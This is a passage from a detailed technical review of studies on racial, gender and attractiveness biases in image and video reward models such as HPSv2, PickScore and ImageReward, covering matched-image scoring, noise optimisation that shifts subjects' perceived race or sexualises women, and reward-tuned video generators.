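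Even with these limits, simple co-occurrence accounts for most of the variation in gender bias between words, which makes it a better explanation than size or architecture. The rest could come from the training process itself or from indirect links, such as when a word doesn't often appear with women but often appears with another word that does. To test causation, researchers would need to rebalance the captions and retrain CLIP. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people not perceived as White.

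## Tests with matched images, and what happens when the scores are maximised

None of the correlation studies tested a reward model, but Abdel Magid and colleagues tested several in an audit that appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They scored matched images to see whether perceived race and gender affect the score. Then they used an optimiser to raise the score and recorded how the people in the pictures changed. Every reward model they tested favoured some groups over others, but the effects of optimisation varied widely. Optimising for two of the models turned most non-White subjects White, according to the audit's own labels. Optimising for PickScore changed the racial mix much less but made many pictures sexual, especially those of women.

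### Scores for matched images

The scoring tests ran PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, VQAScore and CLIP on three collections of generated images. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in jobs and other settings. Each collection contains sets of nearly identical images in which the person's race or gender varies.

The researchers paired the images with captions such as "A photo of a competent person" or "A photo of a nurse". Some of the adjectives came from two psychological models of stereotypes, which cover warmth, competence, power and political outlook. Others came from a benchmark for image generators and include loaded words such as "thug" and "exotic". For each model, collection and caption, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted

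s = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

where s is the score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last coefficient captures anything specific to a combination, such as Black women. Suppose the average scores were 0.2 for White men, 0.1 for White women, 0.0 for Black men and −0.3 for Black women. With White men as the reference group, the race coefficient is −0.2 and the gender coefficient is −0.1. Those two alone would put Black women at −0.1, so the interaction coefficient is the remaining −0.2.

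Captions naming an occupation produced the largest gaps, particularly in CausalFace. On average across the models, 27.4 of the 30 captions with the largest gender differences named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions. These counts are less striking if most of the captions tested named occupations. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where clothing and background also suggest the job. A plain face gives a scorer little except the person's appearance to match with the word "nurse". In SocialCounterfactuals, large gender gaps came from occupations and also from words that suggest submission, threat or sexuality, such as "meek", "terrorist" and "seductive". Captions about progressive or conservative beliefs produced some of the larger racial gaps.

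Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gender gap in scores for each occupation with the share of women in that job, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The models tended to score faces of the majority gender in a job higher for that job, a pattern that contrastive training on web captions could produce. But men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, and the reverse did not happen for mostly male jobs. Employment shares alone cannot explain this asymmetry, though web images that under-represent women in mostly female jobs could.

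Both pictures in a matched pair fit the caption, since a nurse can be a man or a woman. If a scorer follows employment figures, the picture of the more typical person gets the higher score. A developer who uses the score to choose between the two pictures will repeatedly choose that person, which makes the output less varied than the workforce itself.

To compare racial groups, the researchers ranked the images within each matched set by score, then averaged the ranks over genders and sets. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest, with White men above White women, and images of Asian people lowest. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. Ranks don't show how large the gaps are. If the White person's image scored just 0.001 higher in every set, White people would have an average rank of 1.

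HPSv2 and ImageReward also ranked White people highest for negative captions, such as "A photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore, which relies on a question-answering model, ranked White people above Black people for positive captions and below them for negative ones.

HPSv2 scores images as if White subjects received a fixed bonus, whatever the caption. VQAScore's bias instead links groups to meanings, so a high score can be unfavourable. For a caption about a dishonest person, for example, a higher score means the model rates the picture as more likely to show one. Averaging over positive and negative captions would partly cancel this bias and could make VQAScore look fairer than it is.

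The matched images also differ in ways other than race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention earrings, facial hair and small changes in the background. Averaging over many sets removes the effect of these differences if they are random, but not if they vary with race or gender, as earrings often do. The image generator may also draw some groups less well, in which case a lower score would partly reflect worse image quality.

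This objection cannot easily explain the occupational pattern. The models scored the same CausalFace faces under every occupation, so any flaw in a face was present whatever the caption. The objection is a more serious problem for the advantage of White subjects under HPSv2 and ImageReward, which is the same for all captions. However, that advantage appeared in three collections with different origins, which makes a shared flaw less likely. Having people rate the images' technical quality would be a more direct check.

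### How small gaps grow

A gap that is barely noticeable between two images can still change who appears in a generator's output. The mathematics is simplest for reinforcement learning, which typically raises the average reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original generator produces image y for a given prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

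Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The constant β sets how large the penalty is for a given move.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

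R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

The terms β and λ are the same for every image. Solving for π(y) therefore leaves

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Each image's new probability is its old probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the total is 1.

Suppose a generator shows two groups equally often and every image of group A scores Δ higher than every image of group B. After training, group A's share is

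1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/β))

With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 gives group A a share of 62%, and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88%. The share depends only on the ratio of the gap to β. If a developer lowers β to 0.02 to reach a higher reward, the gap of 0.05 gives group A a share of 92%.

Real images vary within each group, so each group's share after training depends on its average of exp(R/β), and the highest-scoring images contribute most to that average. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. At β = 0.1, the more varied group ends up with 65% of the images. Equal average scores on matched images therefore do not guarantee equal shares after training.

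The audit's coefficients cannot go directly into this formula, because β applies to raw rewards and the audit rescaled its scores. But training experiments have found a similar effect. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with CLIP-based rewards, using the common methods DPO and GRPO, and found that the range of races and genders in the generated images narrowed.

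### Optimising the starting noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues left the generators' weights unchanged and optimised the starting noise instead, with the method that Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced in *ReNO* (2024). It works with generators that produce a finished image in a single step, because gradients often become unstable when a program has to compute them through dozens of steps of noise removal. Starting from random noise, the program repeats this cycle:

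1. The generator turns the current noise into an image.
2. The reward model scores the image.
3. The program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the noise would most increase the reward plus a regularisation term. It shortens the gradient if its length exceeds 0.1.
4. The program moves the noise in that direction and adds 90% of its previous move, which gives the search momentum.

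At the end, it returns the image with the highest reward from the whole run. Leaving out the momentum and the limit on the gradient, the update is

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + η ∇[K(ε(t)) + λ R(G(ε(t), p), p)]

where ε is the noise, G the generator, p the prompt, R the reward model, η the learning rate and λ the weight on the reward. The regularisation term is

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

with d the number of values in the noise. This term is largest when the noise has length √(d − 1), which is about the length of ordinary random noise. It keeps the noise at a normal length but does not pull it back to where it started. Noise that produces a Black woman and noise that produces a White man can have exactly the same length, so nothing in the objective protects the identity of the person in the first image.

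Eyring and colleagues found that people preferred the optimised images to those of the unmodified generator, SD-Turbo, in up to 77% of comparisons. They also reported that images generated from the same prompt became more varied, with their average similarity falling from 0.382 to 0.246 on one measure. But that measure compares whole images, so the similarity score could fall because layouts and colours became more varied, even if the people shown became more alike.

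The audit pushed the method harder than its designers did. Eyring and colleagues used 50 steps and recommended combining four reward models, so that the optimiser could not exploit the weaknesses of any one of them. They expected the limit on the gradient to prevent major changes to the image. Abdel Magid and colleagues used 100 steps and one reward model at a time. Doubling the steps more than doubles how far the noise can move, because momentum builds up over the first steps. Using one reward model at a time is necessary to isolate each model's effect, but the results are closer to a stress test than to a forecast for someone who follows the recommended settings.

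### Sexualised images

To measure sexualisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts covered 504 combinations of two genders, six races or ethnicities, and 35 everyday objects and settings, including versions that left out the race, the activity or both. The researchers ran them on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD.

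One measure was a classifier with four levels of explicit content, from neutral to high, with anything above neutral counting as explicit. The other was the exposed share of the visible person:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

with each term an area in pixels. Facial skin does not count as exposure, so a close-up portrait does not get a high value.

PickScore had the largest effect on both the share of explicit images and skin exposure. On average, optimisation raised the explicit share by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, a ratio of 2.7. The increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for women. With PixArt-α DMD, the explicit share rose by as much as 25 points. ImageReward and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor showed a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo.

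Counting the mildest level of explicit content raises the totals but does not by itself explain the difference between women and men. The classifier may be more likely to flag a woman than a man in the same clothes, a common problem with such tools. The skin measure partly guards against this because it depends on areas of skin and clothing rather than on a judgment about what is explicit.

The preference data are a likely source. The audit cites earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, so that dataset clearly contained sexual content. By contrast, a language model cleaned up the prompts for HPSv2, and ImageReward's annotators rated images for harmlessness as well as quality. The generator also matters, since the same reward model had different effects with different generators.

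### Changes in perceived race and gender

The next experiment used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". A generator might produce few images of Asian or Latino doctors from such a prompt, so the researchers had to find starting noise that would produce them. They first used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make three reference pictures for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, with prompts that specified all three.

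They then searched for noise that would make a one-step generator produce a similar person. The prompt included the gender and occupation for 200 steps, and only the occupation for another 200. They used CLIP to compare each image with the reference pictures and with descriptions such as "Black female doctor". They started the reward optimisation from the resulting noise.

The search often failed. The audit's classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino, whereas an even split would have given 450 per racial group.

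As a baseline, Abdel Magid and colleagues used the fine-detail reward, which uses no training data. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and measures how much fine detail each contains. According to the main text, the baseline increases fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards images with less of it. The researchers both maximised and minimised every reward, and the baseline barely changed the racial mix either way, so the discrepancy has little effect on the results.

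| Reward | Non-White subjects relabelled White | White share of all images after maximising (62% at the start) | White share after minimising | Women relabelled as men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2% | 95% | 52% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 90% | 63% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 67% | 60% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 54% | 63% | 11.1% |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | 19.9% | 44% | 66% | 8.3% |
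| Fine-detail baseline | 19.6% | 61% | 62% | 8.8% |

The rates for non-White subjects average the Asian, Black and Latino figures with equal weight, so the 78 Latino images count as much as the 461 Black ones. The White shares combine the published rates of change with the number of starting images in each group.

With the baseline alone, the labels of about a fifth of non-White subjects changed to White. This much drift can occur without a biased reward, and may come from the generator returning to its usual output or from errors in the labels. The rate was similar with PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, but 17 points higher with CLIP, 57 with ImageReward and 70 with HPSv2.

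The reversed runs support the view that HPSv2 pushes images in a particular direction. Maximising its score left 95% of the images labelled White, compared with 52% when the score was minimised. If optimisation only disturbed the faces and the generator then returned to its defaults, the two results would be similar, as they are for the baseline.

HPSv2 and ImageReward both ranked White people highest in the scoring tests, which fits these results. The other models fit less well. CLIP ranked Black people last, but maximising its score relabelled 54% of Asian subjects and only 35% of Black subjects. Maximising the aesthetic predictor's score reduced the White share to 44%. Score differences between finished images evidently predict the effects of optimisation imperfectly, since an optimiser can only follow changes the generator can produce. The audit did not optimise VQAScore, so it is unknown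 whether its reversal for negative captions carries over to generated images.

### What the comparison with CLIP implies

HPSv2 and PickScore were both fine-tuned from CLIP-type encoders of the same size as ReNO's CLIP reward, ViT-H/14, so comparing the three comes close to holding the encoder fixed while varying the preference data. The rates of racial drift were 36.2% for CLIP, 89.2% for HPSv2 and 21.0% for PickScore. They should have been similar if the drift came mainly from the encoder, but fine-tuning coincided with much more drift in HPSv2 and less in PickScore.

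If HPSv2 inherited all of CLIP's 17 points above the baseline and the effects add up, the encoder would account for about a quarter of HPSv2's 70 points, and the preference data and fine-tuning for the rest. ImageReward supports this reading, because it resembles HPSv2 despite using a different base model, BLIP. Both models learned from rankings by recruited annotators, and many of the prompts behind both datasets came from the same collection of user prompts. This reading also fits Mannering and colleagues' finding that attractiveness was the strongest correlate of the score in four of five preference-trained models but not in plain CLIP. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces how biases in preference data carry over into generated video.

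The audit cannot tell whether the annotators favoured White people or the generators whose pictures they compared drew White people better.

The results for gender show the opposite pattern. Maximising CLIP's score relabelled 25.8% of women as men, compared with 16.2% for HPSv2, 11.1% for PickScore and 8.8% for the baseline. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened a gender bias already in the encoder. One bias in a reward model can therefore come mostly from its preference data, while another in the same model comes mostly from its encoder.

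The gap between CLIP and HPSv2 is best treated as a rough estimate, partly because the optimiser may not have pushed equally hard on every score. Eyring and colleagues, who chose the weights for using four rewards together, calculate that after adjusting for each score's range, ImageReward counts four times as much as HPSv2 or CLIP and eight times as much as PickScore. The audit also lists a weight of 0.01 for CLIP, where the original paper lists 1.0. This may only mean that the audit's CLIP scores run from 0 to 100, but if they don't, the optimiser pushed far less hard on CLIP. The limit on the gradient reduces such differences but may not remove them. Weak pressure is a poor explanation for PickScore's low racial drift, because PickScore changed clothing and poses more than any other reward.

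The other reason is that the search for starting noise had already used a CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14, to raise the similarity between each image and words such as "doctor". There may then have been less room to raise a related CLIP score for "photo of a doctor", so maximising it may have changed the person less. Starting from ordinary noise that happens to produce the right person would avoid this, but rare combinations would take many more attempts.

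### Measuring perceived race with CLIP

The labels behind these results also come from CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of Chicago Face Database portraits for each of eight groups. They then used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP to label each generated image with the group whose average had the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

This rule always assigns a label, even when the top two similarities are nearly equal. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the anchor for Black women and 0.60 with the one for White women. If brighter lighting lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the label changes even though the person is the same. The anchors come from plain studio portraits, while the generated images show pilots beside aircraft and cooks in kitchens, so clothing and surroundings can also affect the comparison.

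Optimisation makes the problem harder because it may change the classifier's label as well as the face. The optimiser searches for whatever raises the reward, so if the reward model and the classifier respond to the same superficial features, it can shift the label by changing those features. This risk is greatest for the aesthetic predictor, because it is a linear function of CLIP-L embeddings and the classifier's labels are based on the same type of embedding. The predictor's surprising result, a fall in the White share from 62% to 44%, is therefore the least trustworthy in the audit.

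However, a shared encoder cannot explain the main finding. ImageReward does not contain CLIP, yet maximising its score led the classifier to relabel 76.1% of non-White subjects as White. Plain CLIP is at least as closely related to the classifier as HPSv2 is, but maximising its score had much less effect. The published examples also show visible changes in skin tone and facial appearance. The ordering of the reward models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

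A general preference for brighter pictures is harder to rule out, because it could shift the labels regardless of which encoder a reward model uses. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried classifying skin tone instead, but found that lighting and shading affected the results too much and that skin tone does not capture features such as hair texture. They do not report having human raters check the race and gender labels.

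Such labels can be unreliable. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a CLIP classifier on 2,500 real photographs, 500 for each of five racial groups. The classifier averaged 76.7% accuracy across the groups but recognised only 51.6% of the White faces as White. It compared photos with written descriptions rather than with averaged portraits, so its error rates do not apply directly to the audit. The audit's classifier may even label too many faces White, since it labelled so many of the audit's starting images White and so few Latino.

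Random labelling errors would affect the baseline too, so subtracting the baseline removes some of them. It does not remove errors that grow with how much the image changes, and a reward for fine detail may change faces much less than HPSv2 does. PickScore is a useful second comparison because it altered bodies and clothing considerably without increasing the White share. For an accurate estimate, people would need to label a sample of images from before and after optimisation, without knowing which was which.

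## Studies that follow a bias from annotators to generated images and video

The audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues started from finished reward models. Two other studies cover more stages, from people's choices through reward scores to the final output. *From Preferences to Prejudice*, by Cai, Qiu and colleagues, examines gender and ethnicity in video, and Mannering and colleagues examine the attractiveness of faces in images.

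Both studies found biases in reward models that were weak or reversed in CLIP, which suggests that the preference data is an important source of these biases. The evidence is good for attractiveness and for the bias towards men in one version of HPSv2. It is poor for ethnicity, partly because the published video figures use an inconsistent baseline. When recalculated, those figures show that the video models generated White people about 90% of the time both before and after tuning.

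### What the annotators chose

Cai and colleagues began with HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the preference datasets used to train HPSv2 and PickScore. They kept comparisons involving any of 42 everyday actions, such as baking or fishing, that earlier research had linked to a gender or an ethnic group. A language model extracted the action and the person's gender and ethnicity from each caption, and three multimodal language models labelled the people in the images. This left 28,783 comparisons covering 29 actions in HPDv2, and 14,958 covering 19 actions in Pick-a-Pic.

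According to an earlier version of *From Preferences to Prejudice*, HPDv2's annotators favoured men for 18 actions and women for 7, while Pick-a-Pic's users favoured women for 11 and men for 5. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about 21% of the time. So HPDv2 shows some evidence of a tilt towards men, but Pick-a-Pic's tilt towards women could easily be chance.

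Some of these choices may not reflect a preference for either gender. If a caption contains the word "fisherman", an annotator has good reason to choose the picture of a man. The published description of the method includes no step for removing captions that name a gender. The generators may also have drawn one gender better than the other for some actions.

The ethnicity figures are even harder to interpret. Of the people in the chosen images, 43.3% are White in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic, which Cai and colleagues describe as a strong preference for the White group. But identifying a preference requires comparing the chosen images with the rejected ones. If the generators had made 43% of the people in all the images White, annotators who chose at random would produce the same figure.

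Mannering and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people on real photographs. They told 47 participants that every face was AI-generated, although half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. One group ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". The participants then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

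Each set contained two real photographs. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive the participant had found the higher-ranked photograph than the lower-ranked one, averaged over all sets. This difference was above zero in both groups (p = 0.0018 for quality and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference) and larger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). Participants therefore tended to rank attractive faces higher even when asked to judge only image quality. The p-values are evidence against chance as an explanation, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

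These are real photographs, so badly generated faces cannot explain the result. Celebrity recognition probably does not explain it either, because faces that participants found familiar did not rank significantly higher. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their earlier choices. Good lighting can also make both the face more attractive and the photograph better. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but the photographs could still differ in quality in other ways.

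The wording of the instructions matters because it differs between the large preference datasets. Pick-a-Pic users were told to click the image they personally preferred. The instructions for the HPD datasets combined aesthetic appeal with image quality and fit to the prompt, and those for ImageReward mentioned fit, fidelity and harmlessness. If the result of the user study carries over, ImageReward should favour attractive faces less than PickScore does.

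### Gender in the reward scores

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of 42 actions, two genders and seven ethnic groups (White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern), for a total of 58,800. The captions used for scoring left out gender, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", so they fitted pictures of men and women equally well.

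The researchers rescaled each model's scores by their mean and standard deviation. For each action and ethnic group, they subtracted the average score for women from the average score for men, then averaged the results. A positive gap means that pictures of men score higher:

| Scorer | Gender gap, in standard deviations | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | | |
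| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | +0.68 | below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

HPSv2.0 favoured men in all seven ethnic groups, by 0.48 to 0.73 standard deviations. This is consistent with the tilt towards men in its training data, HPDv2.

Cai and colleagues write that HPSv2.1 and PickScore prefer women and that this matches the models' training data. But CLIP already had a small gap in the same direction, and neither model's average gap differs significantly from CLIP's. PickScore does differ significantly from CLIP for Latino people, where it favoured women (a gap of −0.35), and for Indian people, where it favoured men (0.15), but these changes partly cancel in the average.

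The most informative result is the contrast between the two versions of HPSv2, whose gender gaps differ by 0.70 standard deviations on the same pictures. Both start from the same type of encoder, but HPSv2.1 learned from a newer dataset, HPDv2.1, which its developers have not released. The shared encoder cannot explain the difference, so it must have arisen during fine-tuning, probably from the data. Outside researchers cannot find out what changed without access to HPDv2.1. A bias result for "HPSv2" also means little without a version number.

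The comparison with CLIP is less exact. Cai and colleagues say all three reward models start from OpenAI's CLIP, but HPSv2 starts from an OpenCLIP model trained on different data. If the baseline scores come from OpenAI's encoder, part of HPSv2's change from CLIP reflects the difference between the two encoders. This difference is unlikely to explain the shift of 0.68 in HPSv2.0, because HPSv2.1 barely shifted.

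FLUX also generated each picture separately, so the images were not matched, and the men and women may have had different kitchens, clothes and poses. Three human reviewers checked 100 of the pictures, and a majority agreed that the intended gender and ethnicity were visible in 97, but this does not make the backgrounds comparable. However, every scorer rated the same pictures, so differences between the pictures cannot alone explain why the scorers' results differ.

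### Ethnicity in the reward scores

For ethnicity, the captions described only "a person", and the researchers turned the average scores into shares. If z_g is the average standardised score of group g for one action, its share is

share(g) = exp(z_g) / Σ_h exp(z_h)

where the sum runs over the seven groups. They then subtracted 1/7, so a deviation of 0 means that a group received exactly an equal share. These shares only express differences in scores and do not count people. If one group scored 0.3 standard deviations above six equal groups, its share would be 1.35/7.35 = 18.4%, a deviation of 0.041. A deviation that looks tiny can therefore stand for a sizeable difference in scores.

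White people had a deviation of 0.018 under CLIP, −0.042 under HPSv2.0, −0.019 under HPSv2.1 and 0.007 under PickScore. Their score relative to the other groups was significantly lower under both versions of HPSv2 than under CLIP, and under HPSv2.0 they had the lowest share of all seven groups. This contradicts the conclusion in *From Preferences to Prejudice* that reward models inherit and amplify a preference for White people from their training data.

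This result also conflicts with the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which HPSv2 ranked White people highest. The captions were different, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. The audit is more convincing on this point because it compared nearly identical images. When images are less closely matched, other differences can affect the scores. For example, FLUX may draw a Middle Eastern person's kitchen with richer colours than a White person's kitchen, and a model trained on aesthetic choices could reward the colours.

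Cai and colleagues measure ethnic diversity with Simpson's index, the probability that two random draws come from different groups, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. With seven groups, its maximum is 6/7, or 0.857, reached when all groups have equal shares. The index was 0.8495 for CLIP, 0.8492 for HPSv2.0, 0.8470 for HPSv2.1 and 0.8483 for PickScore. The researchers interpret the lower values as reduced diversity after fine-tuning, but the largest change is 0.0025 and none is statistically significant.

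The index could hardly have changed much, because it depends on squared deviations and a deviation of 0.04 lowers it by only 0.0016. The figures for each group are more informative and indicate that fine-tuning changed which groups scored higher without making any one group dominant.

### Attractiveness in the reward scores

Mannering and colleagues edited faces instead of generating new ones. They took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can alter one labelled attribute of a face and leave the rest roughly the same. They edited each of the dataset's 40 attributes, which include "young", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". Each edit had four random strengths, some increasing the attribute and some reducing it, which made 16,000 images. They then measured how strongly each model's score correlated with the strength of each edit, using the caption "a photo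 of a face":

| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| CLIP | Not among the top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |
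| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | Not among the top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |

CLIP's fifth-strongest correlation was −0.27, so any correlation with attractiveness was no stronger than that. In HPSv2.1, attractiveness alone accounts for 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in scores among the 400 images with that edit.

For some attributes, CLIP and a reward model have opposite biases. Adding lipstick tended to lower the CLIP score (correlation −0.31) but raise the PickScore (0.51), which would not happen if the reward model had only kept CLIP's biases. Bushy eyebrows are the best candidate for an inherited bias, with correlations of 0.33 for CLIP and 0.48 for HPSv2.1. But the correlations are similar for HPSv3 (0.38) and ImageReward (0.32), which do not contain CLIP. A preference shared by annotators or a side effect of the editing could therefore also explain the bushy-eyebrow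 correlations.

CelebA-HQ's "attractive" label records the judgments of particular annotators, not a separate physical feature like a hat, and the edit may also change age, makeup and skin texture. In MPS, attractiveness and a pointy nose have the same correlation to two decimal places. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the editing experiment cannot isolate attractiveness from everything related to it.

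HPSv2.1, PickScore, HPSv3 and MPS all showed some preference for attractive faces whether the caption was empty, named the edited attribute, or was a description written by a language model. Detailed descriptions usually weakened the preference, and they eliminated it in ImageReward. This fits the prediction from the user study, since ImageReward's instructions to annotators stressed quality over taste. But ImageReward also differs from the others in its base model and prompts, so the instructions may be only part of the reason. A weak preference for attractive faces also does not guarantee fairness in other respects, since optimising for ImageReward still caused strong racial drift in the audit.

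Edited images can contain flaws, and the editor may handle some attributes better than others. Mannering and colleagues therefore also tested HPSv3 on real photographs, which formed part of its training data. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of portraits that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5.

They also fitted a LASSO regression, which drops weaker predictors one by one as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attributes, "wearing hat" and "oval face", stayed only up to 0.25. The bias is therefore not just a result of the editing. However, a correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness explains only about 12% of the variation in scores, and better lighting could again contribute to both attractiveness and scores.

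The real-photo test also lacks a control for HPSv3, which is based on Qwen2-VL. The study did not measure whether Qwen2-VL prefers attractive faces before preference training. The other controls rule out CLIP as the source of the bias, but Qwen2-VL may still contribute to it in HPSv3.

In one example, Mannering and colleagues generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and an unattractive version of the same portrait with the far newer GPT-Image-2. The Stable Diffusion picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, yet ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all gave it the higher score. The PickScores were 20.52 and 20.03, which under PickScore's formula give the flawed picture a 62% chance of being preferred. A single pair cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a preference for attractive faces can outweigh visible flaws. The study also simulated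 the effect on leaderboards.

### The gender of people in tuned videos

Cai and colleagues then used these rewards to train a video generator. They started with a version of VideoCrafter-2 that other researchers had retrained to need fewer steps of noise removal, and tuned it separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In each of 200 training steps, the program scored frames from a generated video and adjusted the generator's weights to raise the score. It also applied the ordinary training loss on clips from WebVid-10M, a collection of web videos.

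To measure gender, they prompted each model with an action and an ethnic group but no gender, and made ten videos per prompt. Three multimodal language models labelled the person in 16 frames of each video, and the researchers combined the labels by majority vote. Their measure is

B = (men − women) / (men + women)

which is 1 if every video shows a man, 0 for an even split and −1 if every video shows a woman.

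| Reward used for tuning | Reward model's gender gap | B in the videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

Each change from the untuned model is statistically significant and in the same direction as the reward model's gender gap, but a larger gap does not always produce a larger change. HPSv2.0 has by far the largest gap and produced the smallest change.

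The two columns have different units, so their values cannot be compared directly. The reward gap is measured in standard deviations and has no upper limit, while B is a difference between two proportions and cannot exceed 1. Each reward model's gap can be compared with CLIP's gap, and B for the tuned generator's videos with B for the untuned generator's. The figures do not show that HPSv2.0 amplified a bias of 0.60 into one of 0.91, or that PickScore reversed a bias of −0.12.

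The starting point also affects the comparison, because B could rise by only 0.20 from 0.80 but could fall by 1.80. Using ratios reduces this problem. Before tuning, the video model made about 9 videos of men for each video of a woman. Tuning with HPSv2.0 multiplied this ratio by 2.4, to about 22, whereas HPSv2.1 divided it by 5.8 and PickScore divided it by 4.2. Even by this measure, the reward models with the smallest gaps changed the output most.

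Standardising the scores could explain part of the mismatch, because it removes the raw size of the rewards, but tuning uses the raw values. In tests by Mannering and colleagues, typical scores were around 20 for PickScore and around 0.3 for HPSv2.1. With the same training weight, equal standardised gaps could therefore put very different pressure on the model being tuned. But scale cannot easily explain the difference between two versions of HPSv2.

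The breakdown by ethnic group suggests that the average gap is a poor predictor of how tuning changes the videos. PickScore favoured women most among Latino people, yet the videos of Latino people moved least towards women, with B falling by 0.15. PickScore favoured men among Indian people, yet the videos of Indian people moved furthest towards women, with B falling by 0.61. Across the seven groups, the correlation between PickScore's gender gap and the change in B is −0.72, whereas it would be positive if the gap passed directly into the videos. The correlation for HPSv2.1 is also negative, at −0.33, but seven points are too few for a firm conclusion.

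The experiment also needed a control model tuned without a reward or with plain CLIP. The untuned generator drew mostly men, but the WebVid clips for these actions showed slightly more women than men, with a B of −0.11. Another 200 training steps on those clips might therefore have made the generator draw more women regardless of the reward. For instance, if tuning without a reward lowered B to 0.60, then relative to that control HPSv2.0 would have raised B by 0.31 and HPSv2.1 would have lowered it by 0.37. All three tuned models trained on the same clips for the same number of steps, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.23 still reflects the choice of reward.

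Two existing video models offer a partial check. InstructVideo, which was tuned with HPSv2.0, had a B of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for its base model. The difference is in the expected direction but is not significant. T2V-Turbo-V1, which was trained with rewards from HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text, had a B of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for VideoCrafter-2. This is a significant shift towards men, the opposite of what Cai and colleagues got by tuning with HPSv2.1 alone. The other two rewards may have outweighed HPSv2.1. A developer therefore cannot predict a video model's gender balance from just one of the rewards used to train it.

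### A correction to the ethnicity figures

For ethnicity, the researchers again used prompts about "a person", which gave 42 × 10 = 420 videos per model. They define the deviation score as a group's share minus 1/7, but their published figures do not follow this definition.

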